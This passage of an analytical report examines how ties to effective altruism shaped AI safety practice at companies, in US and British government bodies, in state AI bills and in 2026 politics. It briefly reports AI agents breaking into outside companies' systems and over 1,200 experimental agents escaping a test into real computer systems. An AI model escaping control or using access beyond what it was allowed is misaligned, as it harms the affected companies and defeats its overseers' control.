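Competition has since weakened even the written promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the strongest ties to the movements, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This was its most demanding commitment, and Anthropic gave it up when rivals were close behind, much as the interests view predicts.

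### The same practices under other names

A developer can adopt a safety practice while rejecting the people who promote it. One example is protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's head of security told VentureBeat in late 2023 that protecting Claude's weights was his top priority, and he worried about terrorists and hostile states. Two competitors with no sympathy for EA told VentureBeat that they protected their weights too. Cohere did so because losing them would hurt the business, and AI21 Labs kept its weights secret for a similar reason. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst doesn't think that large language models pose an existential threat, and his chief executive had reportedly criticised EA's "self righteousness" in a letter to staff.

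Both companies published the weights of important new models in March 2024, about two months after VentureBeat's second article, when openness had become a good way to attract developers. This was consistent with their earlier secrecy, because a trade secret is worth keeping only as long as secrecy helps the business. A company that guarded its weights for fear of terrorists would have needed evidence that the model was harmless before publishing them. The EA rationale can therefore matter even when other companies guard their weights without it, because it can make the practice last much longer.

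Microsoft has gone further than other AI companies in putting safety ideas in its own words. In September 2026 it published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which THE Journal described that month. The code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can finish only by getting around the rules. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute worked for years on this property, which they called corrigibility, but a manager can read the word "humanist" without thinking of them.

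The resemblance may not be a coincidence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, co-founded DeepMind, where people discussed the control of advanced AI from the beginning. He could have brought the ideas to Microsoft under a different name. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

According to Curi and Caputo, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those trying to spread a more positive message about AI. He evidently thought this message was compatible with a rule that models must accept shutdown. If other companies follow, such rules could spread even as the people who first asked for them become less popular.

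Leaders of AI companies with both strong and weak ties to the movements also called for slower development in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several outside companies' systems. They were Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman had ties to EA, and Musk leads a company with no close connection to it. The break-ins were the most obvious reason for all four leaders' calls, and they frightened people whether or not they had read the movements' writing.

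The calls were still only talk, the lowest degree of uptake. A chief executive may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic plans to use its models to build better models, and expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Musk's record raises a similar doubt, since he signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause and launched xAI the same year. The gap between the four men's words and their companies' actions looks much the same at companies with strong and weak ties to EA, so the companies' interests explain it better than the EA label does.

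### When a business case is enough

Management researchers use the term "issue selling" for attempts to get a company to pay attention to a problem. Lynne Andersson and Thomas Bateman, in *Individual Environmental Initiative* (2000), studied employees who had championed environmental causes in American businesses. They found that it mattered how the employees framed and presented the issue and whether they gathered allies, as well as how good the cause was. Scott Sonenshein, in *Crafting Social Issues at Work* (2006), examined how what such employees say differs from what they believe. They may add reasons they don't much care about, such as profit, or leave out the moral reasons that motivated them.

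Safety researchers face the same choice, and a business case will often be enough. Suppose a test costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a data leak that would cost the company $500 million by 2 percentage points. The test saves the company $10 million in expectation, so the manager should approve it. Mentioning humanity's future would only distract from that argument.

The business case fails when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose instead that the $5 million test lowers the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 1 in 100,000. The test is then worth $20 million to the world, but at most $1 million to the shareholders of a $100 billion company, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Insurance can't be relied on to cover the rest, since Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused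 by AI. The company would then run the test only if a law required it or a manager cared about the harm to outsiders.

Moral language can also work better than business language in some companies. David Mayer, Madeline Ong and colleagues, including Sonenshein, found in *The Money or the Morals?* (2019) that moral arguments were more persuasive when employees connected them to the organisation's own values. An invented example shows how a company's growth can change the best choice. Say that a business argument persuades 60 per cent of all managers, while a moral one persuades 80 per cent of those who joined for the company's mission and 30 per cent of the rest. If a share *m* of managers joined for the mission, the moral argument persuades

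80*m* + 30(1 − *m*) = 30 + 50*m*

per cent of them. It beats the business argument only when *m* is above 0.6.

Anthropic was probably well above such a threshold in 2021, because its founders had left OpenAI over safety. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and Nolan's sources told her that it has at times struggled to keep its early culture as it grew. If many of the newcomers came for the work or the pay, a safety researcher there would do better to talk about customers and liability, even if her own beliefs and the founders' haven't changed. Hiring may therefore explain the drift away from EA's vocabulary as much as politics does. But if a researcher has always defended her tests as good business, she has little argument for running one that isn't.

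## Appointments and advice in government

Unlike companies, governments have to answer to voters for who advises them and who pays those advisers. From 2023, reporters and members of Congress raised questions about the advisory roles and funding of people in Washington with ties to effective altruism.

### Fellows paid from outside

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in a Fortune newsletter, described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The fellows were placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit then about a year old that started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit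 placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Horizon argues that lawmakers struggled to keep up with social media and need staff who understand the next technology. It trains people with technical skills, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find placements of one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* lists Senate offices, the Department of Defense and the RAND Corporation among the hosts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress under a similar model since 1973. Horizon differed because it depended heavily on one funder, which had firm views on AI and whose main donor had invested in Anthropic.

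Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked. The word "covertly" is harder to defend because Horizon lists its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Bordelon also implied that the fellows moved policy towards their funder's wishes, but the placements alone aren't enough evidence of that. Fellows could still be useful to their funder without instructions. It may be enough that Horizon chose people who already worried about the same dangers as the funder, or that fellows hoped to work later at another organisation with the same donor.

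In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a similar charge about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. He wrote to several agencies that such people might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used public records to reconstruct one case. Jason Matheny, an adviser in the Biden White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding.

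Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which national security hawks with no interest in EA also wanted. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions, but its letter came in 2025, more than two years after the first of them. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

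### RAND and the executive order

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies building the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and explain how they protected their model weights. In December Bordelon reported that RAND, a research organisation that has advised the government for decades, had helped write the order.

The evidence was stronger for RAND than for the fellows. Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, said before the signing that RAND was assisting the White House. A spokesman later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Bordelon reported that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Bordelon described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, as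 well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House.

RAND defended this as part of its job. Its spokesman, quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), said that RAND does research on important topics and then shares it. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, complained to VentureBeat of the report's "conspiratorial tone" and said that neither he nor his centre had known about the order. He added that the order's rules on model weights had already appeared in the promises that companies made to the White House in July 2023, months before his team's report on the subject.

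Nevo's point about dates answers the charge that his report produced the rules on weights, but it doesn't address the drafts that other people at RAND had supplied.

In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny demanding that he explain RAND's part in the order. Cruz pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks before Biden signed it. This could be because Alstott shaped the order, because he had helped with the drafts and was recommending in public what the White House already planned, or because his recommendations and the order both borrowed from the July promises.

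Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", when its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, although VentureBeat had reported in January that Matheny left at the end of 2023. The underlying concern was still fair, because Matheny had been a trustee of Anthropic when his organisation helped draft rules that Anthropic would have to obey. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because they help choose its directors.

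The letter also suggests that Cruz, a Republican senator writing in 2024, associated "safety" more with content moderation than with the far future. He used the words "effective altruism" once, to describe Tasha McCauley, a former adjunct researcher at RAND. He wrote at much greater length about censorship, and accused RAND of having helped the administration police speech on social media.

### The fight over Christiano's appointment

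The order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for careful measurement. In November 2023 the government set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST.

On 14 December three Republicans and three Democrats from the House science committee wrote to NIST's director with concerns about grants that the new institute might make to outside groups. They warned that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They didn't want to fund tests that didn't measure what they were supposed to, or research that companies would keep secret, and asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose its partners. Politico reported that RAND was in line for a grant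 and that NIST had announced no competition for the money.

The lawmakers' objections were about method and did not depend on any view of EA. Navaie's findings on the lack of independent replication suggest that these objections had some merit. An open competition would have addressed much of the complaint, whoever won.

The label mattered more in the next dispute. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They were also angry about the hiring process. One source said officials had rushed him through it without telling staff, and the choice reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

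Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" to test whether AI models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as Biden's order specifically required. But he said he understood the scientists' apprehension, because NIST had built its reputation on well-grounded measurement and was now supposed to evaluate "hypothetical risks".

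Raimondo appointed Christiano as head of AI safety in April. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed his doctorate from Berkeley, his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback and his founding of a leading programme for testing models, but didn't mention effective altruism. Ars Technica looked for NIST employees who had publicly said they might leave, and found none.

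The report of a revolt therefore rests on at least two anonymous sources, and the threats may have come from a handful of people. Even if many staff were angry, their anger could have had any or all of four causes: the EA label, Christiano's actual views on extinction, the speed of the process and interference from above. NIST staff could have objected to the last two whoever the candidate was. The label did not stop the appointment, which a cabinet secretary wanted.

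The institute is also hard to describe as a branch of the movement. Of its seven announced leaders, apparently only Christiano had well-known ties to EA. Another leader, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich, had written a book on how large-scale philanthropy can undermine democracy. Still, Christiano's job was to design and run the tests, which gave him more say over what the institute looked for than his position as one of seven leaders suggests.

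### Dropping the word "safety"

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and observers expected the institute's focus to change. Congress had already considered renaming it. Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who had written to NIST in 2023, doubted the field's methods but was willing to keep the institute. He planned to reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

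On 3 June 2025 the administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Like Cruz, he attacked control over speech and business, and he didn't mention effective altruism. The institute's duties also changed, as the department's lists from before and after the renaming show.

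| Announced duties in April 2024 | Duties in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for abilities that threaten national security | The same, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples |
| Advise on testing and on reducing risks | Guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Seek common approaches to testing with other countries | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |
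| Work with civil society groups | None |
| None | Compare American and foreign AI, and look for backdoors in rivals' systems |

Testing for dangerous abilities remained almost unchanged after the renaming. It was also the task most clearly linked to the movements, since Christiano had founded one of the first groups to do it. But testing doesn't depend on their philosophy, as the bioweapons example showed, and an administration hostile to "safety" could defend it as national security. The new list of duties omits the consultation with civil society that Reich was to have led, though that work had much weaker ties to EA. Neither the old list nor the new one mentions loss of human control, so the renaming didn't remove it from the announced duties.

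People disagreed about how significant the change was. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the change marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Apart from testing, which MacKenzie described more accurately, Carvao was closer to the truth about nearly everything on the list.

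Later events damaged the centre more than the name did. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and a successor resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Its staff then came under closer political control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described a recent request that officials at the centre report informally to a White House office.

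The White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some people argue that a closer link to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. But an unpublished framework does little to reassure a public that already distrusts AI companies.

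The centre's funding has stayed about the same. In March 2024 the Senate's majority leader announced up to $10 million to establish the institute, as it was then called, and its allocation in 2026 was $10 million a year. It never had the power to stop a release under either president. On the scale of four degrees of uptake, the US government wrote testing into policy and gave it a small staff, and dropping the word "safety" from the centre's name changed neither.

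The centre has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Written as one word, it is also the title of the Bostrom book that brought many people into the movements.

### Why Britain was calmer

Britain's institute had equally direct ties. It began in 2023 as a taskforce under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, with £100 million in funding. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had recently called for a slower race towards "God-like" AI. Christiano sat on its advisory board with Bengio and senior national security officials, and the evaluation group he had founded was among its first partners.

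These links attracted criticism. In September 2023 Politico's European edition reported that Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. But British politicians don't appear to have responded with demands like Cruz's for names and payments.

Party politics is the most likely reason. A Conservative prime minister founded the British institute and a Labour government kept it, so neither main party could attack it as the other's project. A Democratic president ordered the creation of the American one the year before an election. Britain also had fewer AI companies and investors who stood to lose from stricter rules, and the institute had no power to impose any. It may also have helped that the British government paid for the taskforce with public money, whereas critics in Washington could trace a fellow's salary to a donor.

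In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected to the removal of bias from the remit. The change set back Gebru's side of the argument more than it set back the movements, since the AI Security Institute went on funding alignment research and launched a £15 million programme for it in July.

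Britain dropped the word "safety", but its institute kept working on the control of advanced AI, with an annual budget about eight times that of its American counterpart. The comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many ways, but it is difficult to blame ties to EA for the American institute's troubles when a British body with similar ties grew.

### Influence or expertise

Nevo told VentureBeat that the connections should not be surprising. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so there was "a decent chance" that anyone who had spent long in the field had met them. The field's small size supports his explanation, because a government that wanted experienced people in 2023 had few other options.

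Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Defense, disputes that the expertise was so scarce. He told VentureBeat that many officials had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington". He said the department had already invested heavily in AI safety, and that it was wrong to think effective altruists were duping officials. If Beall is right, the White House had other experts to consult, but officials were less easily influenced than critics of the movement suppose. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND who finds EA's assumptions unhelpful, likewise doubted that anyone could push an ideology through an organisation with so many disciplines.

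An invented example shows how to test Nevo's explanation. Suppose 70 per cent of the people qualified to advise on advanced AI have ties to EA. If a government picks ten advisers from this pool without regard to ties, about seven of them should have ties. The chance that all ten do is about 3 per cent (0.7^10), so ten out of ten would suggest that something besides expertise affected the selection.

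However, even if governments chose fairly from the available experts, that wouldn't settle the matter, because funders helped decide who those experts were. Open Philanthropy paid for the Georgetown centre, for work at RAND and for Horizon's training, which fits the pattern that Ahmed and colleagues described. The advisers could be the best qualified people available and still share blind spots that experts funded by a different donor wouldn't have.

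Lists of jobs and grants can't show whether RAND had undue influence on the executive order or mainly helped officials draft it, because both readings predict the same ties. RAND's drafts would be more informative if the White House released them with its own earlier versions and the advice it received from others. The charge of undue influence would be much stronger if the order's fourth section follows RAND's wording where other experts had disagreed. If RAND mainly put officials' existing decisions into legal language, the charge would be weak, however much money Open Philanthropy had given.

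Horizon could publish how it chooses among applicants, including whether it considers their views on extinction risk, and what part its funders play in placements. For officials on loan, the government could publish who pays them, what investments their employers' donors hold and which decisions they recused themselves from. Records of disagreement would also help, because an adviser who sometimes recommended against a donor's known position, for example on chip exports, is unlikely to be working for the donor.

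Cruz asked RAND for some of this, including a detailed account of its role and the names of staff that other organisations had paid. He also asked for every federal grant connected with misinformation, which was irrelevant to who wrote the fourth section. He didn't ask which of RAND's suggestions the White House had rejected.

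## Bills, elections and the 2026 campaign against effective altruism

State legislatures publish each version of a bill and the votes on it, whereas outsiders can't see what the White House did with RAND's drafts. Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on frontier AI. California's governor vetoed the first, and the other three became law. In September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name.

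### Why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

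Opponents drew attention to that sponsor. From the New World, a blog that campaigned against the bill, named Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn as the AI safety movement's rich backers. It quoted a Pirate Wires article saying that the Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had "drafted the bill in all but name". The blog also complained that supporters had switched from talking about extinction to talking about bioterrorism. Once people connect a bill with EA, they may suspect that even ordinary arguments for it hide its supporters' real reasons.

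But many of the bill's opponents had reasons that didn't depend on EA. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said it "almost seems like science fiction" and asked for a narrower bill on near-term harms. The prominent AI scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it, as did the California Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which the bill would have regulated, lobbied against it. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so From the New World was wrong to claim that almost every relevant party outside EA was opposed.

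The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, so months of attacks on its sponsor hadn't stopped most legislators from voting for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He didn't mention effective altruism in the message.

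Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Its ties to the movement were at least as close, which made it an easy target for opponents. One of its sponsors was the Secure AI Project, led by Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's Future Fund.

From SB 1047 to SB 53, the bill's contents changed much more than its ties to effective altruism. SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing a dangerous model, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Its penalties are also far smaller, at no more than $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $50 million for a model trained with $500 million of computing.

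Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because SB 53 also selects models by size, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The more likely reason is that SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety practices but doesn't let the state punish them for releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous. It therefore placed little burden on companies, and they resisted it less.

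EA-linked groups sponsored both bills, which is evidence against the idea that only the label matters. It could still be that only cost matters, or that opponents use the label against costly rules. Telling these two explanations apart would require an equally demanding bill with no ties to EA.

SB 53 also drew on a report by a group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. One of the group's leaders was Li, who had opposed SB 1047, so Newsom could defend signing an AI safety bill by pointing to the involvement of one of the best-known critics of the last one. This may have helped, but the report also recommended openness over bans, which would cost companies less.

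### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way, but without being replaced by a new bill. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 before signing it in December. The sponsors and their allies stayed the same, but the amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

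| Bill | Outcome | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, annual outside audits from 2026, ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, California | Signed in September 2025 | Published safety framework, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | Amended before signing | Safety protocol, reports within 72 hours, ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
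| RAISE Act, New York, as signed | Signed in December 2025 | Published safety framework, reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026 | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047 would also have required these audits, so one of the vetoed bill's more demanding ideas became law in another state within two years. The bill's central idea, a ban on dangerous releases, has not become law.

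EA came up most in the fight over SB 1047. After SB 53, Sacks's main charge against Anthropic was regulatory capture. When Bores ran for Congress, the AI industry's campaign group Leading the Future used one of its first advertisements to attack him for having worked at Palantir, a contractor for the immigration agency ICE. This was a shrewd choice, because Democratic primary voters were much more likely to have strong feelings about ICE than about effective altruism. These are impressions of the public debate, and a count of the lobbying letters and testimony on each bill would be better evidence.

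The bills had different outcomes mainly because they had different requirements. Three Democratic governors made the decisions, in states where Democrats controlled the legislature, so the outcomes are little evidence of how Republicans respond to the effective altruism label.

### The Pentagon dispute

The best evidence about Republican officials comes from the Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 the department, now also called the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The following winter it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department gave it the supply-chain designation, a label usually meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

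Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth blamed effective altruism when he announced this on 27 February 2026. Forlini quotes him complaining that Anthropic had used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". The administration had connected a costly refusal with EA almost seven months before its September campaign.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Altman said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the department's wording about lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law for its limits, while Anthropic had been punished for demanding limits that would hold even if the law permitted more. Had the two companies sought the same limits, Anthropic's reputation would be the obvious explanation for the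 different treatment. Since they didn't, the department may have cared about the difference in terms or about who was asking, and probably cared about both.

A federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. An appeals court in Washington then declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case over that designation continued. The California ruling supports the view that the government was angry about more than a contract, but the judge found that it was retaliating for public criticism, which any supplier could have made.

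### "Hoax"

The September campaign followed a summer of alarming news. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and got into real computer systems. In an open letter on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, about 1,300 employees of American frontier companies called for a slowdown in AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and the heads of several companies then called for slower development too.

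Trump answered on 14 September in a conversation with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He said "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner reports that he also compared fears of AI on social media to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. His supporters know these comparisons well, and Republicans can see from them which side to take without knowing anything about AI.

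Other officials named effective altruism as the enemy. The Department of War published its post about "Americanism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind both EA and the calls for AI safety. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini remarks that officials in this administration rarely take the same public position on AI, but that they did on EA. They may have planned the attacks together or simply followed the president's lead, but either way the attacks would give Republican voters and legislators a clear cue.

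The most detailed attack was a private memo that circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. It claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, report that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote it with Trump in mind. The memo accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families", hypothetical future people before the living and machine minds before Americans. It also brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried. It named both Amodeis as builders of the EA network and called their connections "The Anthropic knot".

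The memo almost exactly matches the second view's account of how an association does harm. Shrimp and digital minds were among the causes that scored worst in Rethink Priorities' tests. None of the passages Curi and Caputo quote disputes a finding about AI. The author didn't directly tie abortion or veganism to Dario Amodei, and didn't need to if readers would make the connection themselves. The memo was also wrong about Amodei's role. He signed the Giving What We Can pledge early, but Ord and MacAskill founded the movement.

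Hostility to EA extends beyond Trump's circle. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor has an obvious interest in the matter, as do many of the people on both sides who make such claims.

### "A little too weird"

Months before the memo, some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it. A senior official explained to Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

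Officials turned down the meeting because of Amodei's reputation, even though he runs one of the most important AI companies in the world. This is the most direct evidence in the record that a reputation kept someone from reaching a decision-maker. Without the meeting, Amodei couldn't argue to the president in person for testing or anything else.

However, the story comes from one anonymous official, who didn't mention effective altruism, and "weird" could refer to Amodei's manner, his politics or his opinions about AI. Curi and Caputo add that the White House and its allies think Anthropic has too many Biden-era liberals, Democrats and "strange Californians". EA's members are mostly on the left, so the movement's reputation and the company's politics are hard to separate.

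The loss of access didn't last, either. On 29 September, five days after the memo became public, Amodei met Trump at the White House. Others at the meeting included Musk, Huang, Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Anthropic was apparently too important to leave out of a meeting of the whole industry. A small non-profit with the same reputation would not have had that advantage, so the label may mainly harm people who have nothing else to offer a politician.

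### What the president signed

Although Trump had just called the danger a hoax, the meeting led him and six companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Calls for tighter rules were growing at the time, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The practices in the accord resemble what safety advocates had been asking companies to adopt for years, and the administration accepted them while it was attacking the people best known for proposing them.

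It didn't accept any power to enforce them. Trump stressed self-regulation over government rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore reached the second degree of uptake, a written policy, but let each company decide whether a bad audit would delay anything. The governors of California and New York, who had no quarrel with effective altruists, drew the same line.

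On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The same day, Obernolte, the Republican who had doubted the methods of AI safety research in 2023, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. His change of emphasis is easier to explain by the agents that had just escaped than by any improvement in EA's reputation.

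Forlini reports a worry that the attacks on EA could destroy this common ground. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a conservative student newspaper five days before the election, shows how they could. Wang claims that effective altruists used the OpenAI incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown, and notes that Anthropic was the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign and the second largest to Lieu's. A Republican who sponsors a safety bill now has to expect people on his own side to raise such connections.

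Wang's evidence is mostly a list of connections. One organiser of the letter has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and used to work for a charity that received money from FTX's Future Fund. Another donated to a campaign group that Anthropic also funds indirectly. These links are real and support the claim that people from the movement helped to organise the letter, but they don't show that 1,300 employees signed it because of EA. The movement may have had a plan ready for an event like the escape of OpenAI's agents, but no effective altruist arranged the escape.

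### Campaign money

Companies and investors paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. Leading the Future, an industry group whose backers include Brockman and the founders of a16z, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic made a first gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Wang traces most of the money of one allied group, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, to Public First. Both figures predate the busiest months of the campaign, so they understate the totals.

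The donors don't divide neatly into industry on one side and EA on the other. Anthropic is part of the industry, and its shares went on sale two weeks after the election. Someone who suspects Sacks of serving investors should also ask whether a company that pays to elect its preferred regulators is doing the same.

Some of the money went to persuading people online. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid over more than a year to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't disclose payment. One that disclosed payment named Build American AI, a group connected with Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a frequent critic of OpenAI, and its finding is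 not certain. If it is right, some of the hostility to doomers that appeared to come from ordinary conservatives was advertising. Sacks had accused the other side of manufacturing public opinion in the same way.

### The midterms

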